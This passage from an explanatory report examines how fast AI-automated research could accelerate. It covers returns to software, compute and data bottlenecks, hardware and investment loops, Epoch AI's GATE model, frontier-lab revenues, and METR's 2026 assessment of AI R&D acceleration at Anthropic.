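Even if r is above 1 when AI takes over the research, it can't stay above 1 forever. There must be some limit to what software can achieve on a fixed stock of chips, and r has to fall to zero by the time software reaches it. The size of an explosion depends on how far away that limit is.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated the loop many times with different values for the initial speed-up, for r and for the distance to the limits of software. They estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, from compute and software together.

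The distance to the limits is the most speculative part. Davidson and Houlden asked various people how far AI software could surpass the human brain in efficiency, then had others review the answers. In a reply to readers, one of the two accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range they used, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

Eth and Davidson see no reason to think that the first AI able to automate AI research will already be close to the limit. Humans were the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, so there is little reason to think they are as intelligent as anything can be. The first such AI will also probably use far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

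This is a good argument that better software is possible, but not that AI will find it quickly. Ord lists several limits well below the ultimate one. There may be a limit to how much today's kind of neural network can improve, and the available training data may not contain what a system needs to learn. Extra efficiency may also add little in areas where no computer can check the answers. In most of these models, S measures how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run, and a vast number of mediocre researchers may not replace one exceptional one. But Ord treats the models as more of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

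An explosion can happen even if r stays above 1 only briefly. Suppose λ is 1, r is 1.4 and the first doubling takes a month. Ten doublings then take just under five months. If r suddenly fell to 0.7, the next ten would take another nine or ten months, so software would have improved a millionfold in little more than a year. If r instead fell to 0.7 after only two doublings, the next ten would take about four years.

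More worryingly, r for a fixed stock of chips may already be below 1. The historical estimates attribute all the gains in software to researchers, but some may have depended on growing compute. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale, which suggests that this effect could be large. Chan and colleagues accept that it would make the published estimates of r too high.

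They reply that other errors could make the estimates too low. Most estimates cover only the first stage of training, although many recent gains have come from later stages. The estimates also measure how many researchers AI can replace, but not how much more a better researcher might achieve. So the shortage of data doesn't by itself favour a slow transition. The objection about compute is more specific, because it concerns growth in compute, which a software-only loop removes. To separate the two effects, Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

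## Whether computing power or data would hold back automated research

Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas, and in machine learning that usually means training or running models on chips. In a software-only explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so a million new researchers would have to share what a few thousand people use today. They could plan their experiments more carefully, but once they had made the best possible use of every chip, more researchers would add nothing. Progress would then slow, because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last. Even Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which predicts that AI will take over more of its own development, says the trend leads to fully autonomous self-improvement only "given enough compute".

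### How easily labour can replace compute

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits total output.

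The standard formula for research that uses compute K and labour L is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

where Y is the pace of progress and α is the weight on compute. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and K, L and Y all start at 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). Multiplying labour by 1,000 shrinks the second term almost to nothing, but the first stays at 0.5, so the pace can't quite double. The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ.

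| σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | 250,000 | none |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Epoch AI quantified the objection with an estimate of σ from American manufacturing, where it is about 0.7 for labour and capital. If the same value applied to AI research, unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast. Davidson, by then at the research organisation Forethought, collected replies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that estimates from across the economy imply limits on the speed-up of between 2 and about 100 times.

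Even if the pace reached the limit of 100, it would then fall as ideas got harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that when σ is below 1, software can keep accelerating only if a fixed number of human researchers could have made it accelerate without any AI. They find this condition fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, the condition from the last section (r > 1) applies unchanged. When σ is exactly 1, there is no limit, but r has to be multiplied by labour's weight, so with equal weights r must exceed 2. Eth and Davidson made an adjustment of this kind when they halved their range for r.

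### What AI companies' choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate σ for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. DeepMind's figures cover the whole period, but Anthropic's begin in 2022 and DeepSeek's in 2023, so the dataset has 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

Most of their data are proxies. Labour is each company's total headcount, including staff who do no research. For compute, they added up estimates of what each company used to train its notable models and assumed that research used a third as much. Wages come from financial statements where these exist, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute is the price of renting chips in the cloud.

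Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. In the first version of the analysis, this gives a σ of 2.58, which means that each time wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. If labour can replace compute just as easily, then in the example above a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress about 330 times as fast.

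The second version replaces compute with the number of experiments near the scale of the company's largest training runs. It gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions give opposite answers from the same spending because a different input becomes cheaper in each. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the largest training run grows a thousandfold. An experiment of fixed size then costs a tenth as much, but one that keeps up with the largest run costs a hundred times as much. Suppose also that wages take up a shrinking share of a company's research budget. If experiments can stay the same size, the company has moved its money towards an input that became cheaper, as it would if compute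 could easily replace people. If experiments have to keep growing, it has spent a growing share of its budget on an input that became more expensive, presumably because people couldn't replace it.

Neither estimate is reliable. The assumption that research uses a third as much compute as training comes from one news report about OpenAI in 2024, and it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-authored, cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. Research would then have used nine times as much compute as the final runs, rather than a third as much. An error of the same size every year wouldn't bias the results, but a ratio that changed over time could.

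The first estimate has problems too. It falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently, which would bring back a limit, though a high one of about 300 times with equal weights. Taking the size of training runs into account also changed the answer completely, when it shouldn't have changed σ much if raw compute were the right thing to count.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the findings inconclusive and suggests better tests. Companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI labour instead of people to save money. It would cost even less to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

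### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson thinks the manufacturing estimates are weak evidence about AI research. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would multiply labour by thousands. They also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to find a higher σ, perhaps because firms reorganise their work around whatever they have most of. These are good reasons to distrust a limit of six, but they don't provide a better number, which depends on what researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips.

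One way around a shortage of compute is to run smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale predicts the full-scale result, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute for one full-scale test. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed saving doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. It speeds up research once, and compute then limits research at the faster pace. For research to keep accelerating, experiments would have to keep shrinking relative to the largest runs and still be informative. Some algorithmic gains also appear only at large scale, so small tests could lead researchers to discard their best ideas.

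Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were a bottleneck, progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This counts against the most extreme version of the objection. But if OpenAI used nine times as much compute on other work as on its final runs in 2024, near-frontier experiments may not yet have been scarce enough at the leading companies to slow progress.

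Better researchers could also choose better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Kokotajlo and fellow forecaster Eli Lifland asked eight AI researchers what would happen if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The researchers' median guess was that progress would be six times as fast. The sample is small and the answers are guesses, but they concern the quality of researchers, which the manufacturing data leave out.

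More efficient code would also free up chips. DeepMind's coding system AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. Such gains can run out quickly, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that when one part of a system improves, the other parts can limit the overall gain. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. Training then still needs 50.5% of the original compute, so the company can run slightly less than twice as many experiments.

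Davidson's most important reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and also twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. The objection assumed that one input was fixed, but here both double, so the formula gives double the pace whatever σ is.

This reply fails if experiments have to keep up with the largest training runs. Better algorithms make those runs more capable too, so an experiment that has to match them still needs the same share of the company's chips. The company could stop raising the capability of its largest models for a while so that experiments need less compute, but it would then be postponing gains in capability to gain efficiency. The algorithms that train models may also improve more slowly than the ones that run them. If the two inputs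 are complements, the one that grows more slowly limits the rate of progress.

Davidson guesses that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. Partly because of conversations with AI researchers, he finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold. He expects such a limit to matter little until AI labour is about 100,000 times the human contribution, but the table already shows a threefold difference at 1,000 times (10 against 32). Taking the bottleneck into account, he gave a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Whitfill and the economist Tom Cunningham, writing for METR (2026), similarly found no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck.

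### Chips for the researchers themselves

Automated researchers also need chips to run on, and a chip running one of the 20 million researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate cannot run experiments at the same time.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this use of chips on its own. The model tracks the share of research tasks that AI can do and how much research it gets from each chip on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly. If AI learns to do more tasks but gets no more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. Efficiency gains alone aren't enough either, because the tasks that humans still have to do would delay everything else.

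AI seems to be learning new tasks fast enough for research to accelerate, but its efficiency may be only just improving fast enough. Tadepalli estimates that the work AI does per unit of compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the research workforce has grown about 2.4-fold a year. That gives a return of 1.07, just above the 1 needed for acceleration, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. The return for learning new tasks is 3.45, though its range also extends below 1. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion. Tadepalli deliberately leaves compute for experiments and training out of the model, so a shortage of either would make an explosion less likely than the simulations suggest.

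### Data that AI can make for itself

AI also needs data to learn from. Developers have relied on internet text, demonstrations by paid experts, and simulated environments for practice. The leading companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer.

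AI can produce good training data where checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, a model can generate many mathematics problems and solutions, and the developer can keep only the solutions that pass a check. Models can also learn from practice, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Parts of AI research are equally easy to check, and when AI does badly at a research task, the developer can study the failure directly.

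In a later essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that an explosion wouldn't need ever more data, because better software needs less data to reach the same capability and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. Davidson is more concerned about data quality. Developers have improved their data largely by filtering human writing and copying human experts, which won't help once AI is better than the experts. The AI would then have to create better examples than any it had seen, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time, which would also take computing power.

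Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of explanations, discussions and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and current models learn poorly from a handful of documents. AI might therefore match human researchers on familiar methods but fall behind them on its own inventions. To catch up, it would have to write a lot of varied practice material or become better at learning from few examples.

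Davidson expects these data problems to slow an explosion without stopping its acceleration. In his example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a shortage of good data made each step 50% longer, they would take six months and one and a half months, so the second would still be much shorter. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

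That argument requires the delay to be about the same at every step. Davidson thinks it would be, because AI would have no human examples to copy at either step. But AI's work might get harder to check as it moved further beyond what people understand. If the second step took eight times as long as it otherwise would, it would last eight months, and progress would be slowing down.

### Skills that are slow to learn

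Davidson accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, expects the delay to be long. He told Transformer that AI research depends on many skills that people learn through experience, such as judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects and running very large computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done.

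Companies could try to record it. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. He thinks that collecting enough recordings to begin would take months, that the first attempt to train on them would fail, and that learning to use such data would take even longer. Delays like these could add several years to the transition.

Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for several leading AI developers, says there is already a shortage of experts who can do this work. For example, teaching a model to resist hidden malicious instructions takes people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and the number available to hire is limited. McIntyre's company sells this expertise, so he has some interest in stressing its scarcity, but he also works with the problem every day.

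For work outside AI research, Davidson argues that learning methods transfer much better than trained models do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method trained networks to master each game. If AI researchers found a method that learned as efficiently as people do, AI would need little data to learn each new job. A thousand people in the same job could record more than 300 years of experience in four months. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most of the work within a year of the explosion, although some companies might refuse to share the data that gives them an advantage.

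However, a thousand four-month recordings can't replace 300 years of one company's history, because none of them shows both a decision and its result five years later. More chips and cameras can't shorten that wait. AI could learn from old records and make predictions, as people do, but it would still need real results to find out where its predictions are wrong.

The difficulty of training AI for work where results come slowly matters less for the software loop if AI can improve algorithms without those skills. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that raise economic output, and only the narrow ones contribute to the loop. AI research could therefore accelerate while AI stayed mediocre at work with slow results, and the wider economy might not speed up with it. But if good research judgement also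 comes only from seeing how large training runs turn out, the loop would have to wait for those runs to finish.

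## The slower loop through chips, investment and economic output

AI could also speed up its own development through hardware, by designing better chips and, with the help of robots, building more of them. AI companies already spend revenue on more computing power. These loops remove the limit that a fixed stock of chips places on a software-only explosion. But each cycle takes longer because it depends on factories, power stations and paying customers.

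### Better chips and more chips

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes two hardware loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (the machines that print chips). Existing factories then produce better chips, and the AI running on those chips does more research. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots do all the work of making more chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

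The table compares these with the software loop. Forethought calls the numbers very rough, and the odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
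| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10⁵ times with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, for much the same reasons as Chan and colleagues. Chip research would probably come next. It is harder to automate than software research because much of the knowledge it needs passes from master to apprentice inside other companies, and checking a new idea often takes a physical experiment. Chip production would come last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has improved relatively slowly.

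The loop with the longest delays is also the most likely to accelerate. If robots could build everything in the supply chain, including more robots, twice as many robots could build twice as much in the same time. Each doubling would take as long as the last, and any improvement in the robots would shorten the next. Raw materials might get harder to extract, but in the past innovation has more than made up for that. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 90% if all three loops run together.

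A feedback loop that starts slowly can take years to produce a large gain, even if it accelerates. Suppose each doubling of effective compute takes 20% less time than the one before. Ten doublings increase effective compute about a thousandfold. If the first doubling takes three months, all ten take just over a year. If the first takes two years because it requires building a factory, all ten take almost nine years.

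Forethought describes three ways the loops could combine. In the gradual scenario, progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and accelerates only once AI has automated chip production too. In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a burst, then progress slows until the hardware loops catch up. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds much faster ways to make chips and build factories.

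The rapid scenario therefore depends on how much time better engineering could cut from the delays. Forethought points out that fruit flies, including their brains, can double in number within days, so complicated computing machinery can already replicate very quickly. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and making flexible chips may take longer. The example shows that physics allows fast copying, but it gives little idea of when anyone will be able to build a chip factory within a month.

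### One turn of the cycle in GATE

*GATE* (2025) presents Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which covers the loop through the whole economy. Like Davidson's simulation, the model links effective compute to the share of tasks AI can do, but it also calculates how much investment would be worthwhile.

The cycle begins when an imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, chips, and research on chips and algorithms. The planner wants to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, so it makes sense to give up some consumption now if automation will make up for it later.

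The money then buys computing power, and each chip costs more when the world's stock of AI chips grows faster. With the default settings, adding 10% to the stock in a year costs about 1.3 times the normal price per chip, adding 50% costs 3.75 times, and adding 100% costs ten times. Epoch AI chose such steep costs because the supply chain is hard to expand. A new chip factory typically takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. The model also removes 30% of the stock each year, as chips fail or become obsolete.

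Research makes computing power cheaper, but spending ten times as much on it makes chips or algorithms improve only about 38% faster. GATE measures research by spending, regardless of who does it. In the model, AI therefore speeds up research only by making the world rich enough to pay for more of it, which leaves out most of the software loop.

The planner then uses some of the computing power to train AI. Under the default settings, full automation requires about 3 × 10³⁶ training operations with 2025 algorithms. Each of roughly the last six tenfold increases before that point lets AI do about another 15% of tasks. AI can also do somewhat harder tasks by using more computation when it runs. Increasing that computation 100-fold has the same effect as increasing training computation tenfold.

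The rest of the computing power runs "digital workers". On moderately difficult tasks, one leading chip from 2024, priced at about $30,000, could do the work of around a thousand people. On the hardest tasks, it would take about 30 such chips to do the work of one person. Digital workers and people together raise output, which gives the planner more to invest, and the cycle repeats.

### What GATE implies about investment and growth

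Epoch AI launched its *GATE* model in 2025 with results in which investment in computing power can exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its share at the time. Most of this spending comes before AI brings in much revenue, because the model's planner expects a huge return from automation. Even under conservative assumptions, the world gathers enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. While that happens, the economy grows by 6% to 60% a year, or 2 to 20 times its recent rate of about 3%.

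Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth picks up well before full automation. With the model's default settings, it can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Exceeding 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, requires automating about 50 to 70% of tasks.

One version of the model adds three obstacles at once to make its forecasts less aggressive. Developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors see a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, and workers whose tasks AI takes over never find other work. The simulated economy still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak. Growth becomes explosive around full automation.

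These results are hard to reconcile with what investors actually do. The optimal investment in GATE for 2025 was about $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. Even the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had promised for the Stargate data centres is only 2% of that. Investment is so high in the model because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, so AI able to do all their work could repay even an enormous outlay. Adding the first two obstacles lowers investment only to about 15% of world output. The model also projects economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

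They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but admit that they can't identify its main cause. The standard version of GATE assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate every task, and that the planner knows this from the start. This gives the planner a large advantage over real investors, who also compete with one another and may fear that rivals or tax authorities will take the profits. GATE's dates and growth rates deserve little weight until someone explains such a large gap.

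Epoch AI doesn't present GATE's numbers as forecasts, and in its guide to the model it calls the quantitative predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable" than the general patterns. GATE assumes that AI can replace people at physical work without robots or other new equipment, and that training data never runs short. Both assumptions make automation too easy. But GATE also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would add to growth, and by default it caps improvement in algorithms at a factor of about 10,000. Forethought's rough estimate of the room for software to improve is a trillionfold, so someone who expects a software explosion will find GATE's projections far too slow.

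### The work that stays hard to automate

The main economic argument for a slower transition comes from Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They build on an observation by the economist William Baumol. As farming became vastly more productive, food got cheaper and farming shrank as a share of the economy, so further gains on farms now add little to total output. In the same way, if AI made software and legal drafting almost free, they would become a small part of the economy, and growth would be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". According to a summary from BBVA OpenMind, this can explain how automation could continue while the growth rate stays constant.

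GATE includes this effect, so its formula can show how strong it would have to be. Suppose the economy needs ten equally important tasks and AI provides unlimited labour for nine of them. The effective labour supply is

L = [0.1 × (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + x₁₀^ρ)]^(1/ρ),

where each x is the work done on one task, relative to the amount before automation, and ρ (rho) sets how badly a shortage of one task holds back the rest. Because ρ is negative, the nine automated tasks drop out of the sum as their x grows without limit. If the same people go on doing the tenth task, what remains is L = 0.1^(1/ρ). At −5, the strictest value GATE allows, L rises to only 1.58 times its old level. Labour has a weight of 0.65 in total output, so with buildings and machinery unchanged, output rises by a factor of 1.58^0.65, or about 1.35.

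An economy that automated 90% of its work would then be only 35% richer. Spread over ten years, that adds about 3% a year. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the assumptions.

| Output after AI automates nine tasks in ten | Displaced workers stop working | Displaced workers move to the tenth task |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest bottleneck (ρ = −5) | 1.35 times | 6 times |
| GATE's default (ρ = −0.65) | 10 times | 45 times |

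The gain is modest only if the bottleneck is severe and displaced workers never move to other work. The default value of ρ comes from estimates for whole economies, and −5 is far outside their range. But those estimates describe economies in which no input was ever close to unlimited. Displaced workers also can't always change occupations, since someone who loses an office job may be unable to become a surgeon or an electrician.

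The bottleneck could also make the transition look further away than it is. In the strictest case, automating 99% of tasks raises output only 1.8 times. The limit disappears when AI can do the last 1%, so an economy that had barely changed for years could then grow very quickly. If the last tasks are physical, such as construction and mining, the chip-production loop needs them too.

### Revenue and who pays for the chips

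Revenue shows whether customers are starting to finance the loop. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year). The total tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, which is faster growth than all but a few companies of any size have ever had.

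Anthropic's figures are now the firmer of the two, because it went public in November 2026 and had to disclose its results. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* puts its revenue for the first nine months of the year at $33.24 billion. About $17 billion of that came in the third quarter, up 47% from the second. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* puts the previous quarter's increase at more than 140%. Four quarters of 47% growth would still multiply revenue almost fivefold. Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026) says the company reported a run rate of $81 billion in its filing and warned that growth might slow sharply.

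OpenAI hasn't published its accounts, so most of its figures come from leaks. An unnamed person gave the figure of $10 billion for its third-quarter revenue. Its adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion comes from documents that *The Wall Street Journal* saw, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*. If both figures are right, customers paid for slightly less than half of OpenAI's spending, and investors paid for the rest. Anthropic's operating loss for the same quarter was $567 million, so its customers covered nearly all its costs.

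Leaked figures can be badly wrong. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's run rate at nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) reports that the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later said it had been close to $50 billion, and attributes the difference to sales that belonged to OpenAI's partners. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report, again based on unnamed sources, that the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below OpenAI's plan.

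The two companies' latest run rates total about $131 billion, some 25% more than in August, which would mean that growth has slowed from about 17% a month to perhaps 8%. The comparison is rough, partly because the companies count revenue differently. The Russian technology site iXBT explains in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) that Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. A pause in OpenAI's growth may also mean only that customers prefer a rival. But a slowdown at both companies would weaken the case for spending ever more on chips.

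OpenAI's commitments depend on growth resuming. Freedom Bunker cites a compute bill of about $750 billion through the end of the decade. Spread over four years, that is nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times the current run rate. The company expects revenue of about $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026. If it falls short, it will need more money from investors, who already lowered their valuation of the company from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion in the autumn.

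### Chips, power and the limits of spending

Chip purchases are limited by what factories can make, and a new factory takes about two years to produce its first chips. If GATE's figure of 30% a year is right, half the chips a company owns when it orders a factory will have failed or become obsolete by then. At that rate of loss, a company that buys the same number of chips every year will see its stock level off at a little over three years' worth of purchases.

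The chips also need electricity. If a chip and its cooling draw about a kilowatt, a million chips need a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. At $40,000 each, those chips cost $40 billion, so AI companies can now afford them faster than utilities can build reactors. GATE does not limit electricity supply. Its only similar limit is the heat that the Earth can safely shed, which allows about 20 billion times the computation available for running AI in 2025. *GATE* lists power supply among the constraints to add in a later version.

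Investment in AI can't outgrow the economy forever. Epoch AI roughly estimated that major AI firms invested $200 billion in computing power in 2024. If that doubled every year, it would pass 10% of today's world output in 2030. Once investment reached the largest share of output that people would accept, it could grow only as fast as the economy. In GATE, the economy grows 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, which is still far slower than recent growth in AI spending.

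AI progress would then slow but not stop. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and better algorithms add a threefold gain, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and rises tenfold in about ten months. If spending stayed flat while chips improved 1.5-fold a year and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a tenfold increase would take about 18 months. But some algorithmic gains may depend on growing compute, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest. If all algorithmic gains stopped when spending stopped growing, better chips alone would take nearly six years to deliver the same increase.

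## METR's measurement of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic

If AI speeds up research enough, capabilities could keep improving quickly even when spending on chips levels off. Outsiders can't easily tell how much AI already helps, because most of the research happens inside a few companies that keep the details secret. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the increase probably comes from using AI in the research.

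### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcounts, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and records of how much more efficient the company's methods had become. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though the most sensitive topics were off limits. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

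In exchange, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the missing material included estimates of how much training had sped up, how much progress came from compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

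Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster too. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

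METR depends on AI companies in some ways. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that the companies give it access to their models and free use of them for its research. Two Anthropic employees also collected and analyzed data for the assessment. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive was calling for an industry-wide slowdown. A finding of rapid acceleration could help the share sale or strengthen the case for a slowdown. These ties and incentives make the missing evidence more important, though they don't show that the finding is wrong.

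### Twice the old pace

METR's main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Taking its other evidence into account, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This overall estimate has a wider range, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project now hold this view, though they still disagree about parts of it. They had expected diminishing returns and the dependence on compute to make such an acceleration difficult.

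Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR got a higher figure by adding newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says three of these finished training between July and October. The last one was therefore ready only around the end of the assessment.

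According to thezvi, only the unreleased models rule out the possibility that the Mythos model brought a single jump and progress then continued at its old rate. They do so by continuing the steeper climb. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year, and one model adds an extra 9. The index gains 19 points that year, 1.9 times its usual amount, but only 10 the next year. If the underlying pace has risen to 19 points a year, the index gains 19 points in both years. However, the unreleased models cover only a few months, and outsiders can't test them.

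The result also depends on how the benchmarks are analysed. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 with different methods, and 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic had barely sped up. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't include this uncertainty, because it is based on a single method.

### From a doubled pace to AI's contribution

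METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. A short calculation converts this share into an AI-driven speed-up, which is the pace of progress with AI's help divided by the pace without it.

If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI's 80% share of the increase is 0.8. Without AI's contribution, the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes progress 2/1.2, or about 1.67, times as fast. This assumes that the causes add up. If they multiply instead, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributes a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Adding AI's 0.8 to the old pace gives a third estimate of 1.8. The differences between these estimates are tiny compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. The table uses the multiplicative estimate.

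| Pace relative to the earlier period | AI explains 50% | AI explains 80% | AI explains all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 times | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.4 |
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.74 | 2 |
| 3 times | 1.73 | 2.41 | 3 |

These figures compare the present with a period when Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI. If that help made research 10% faster, the speed-up compared with having no AI would be about 1.9 instead of 1.74.

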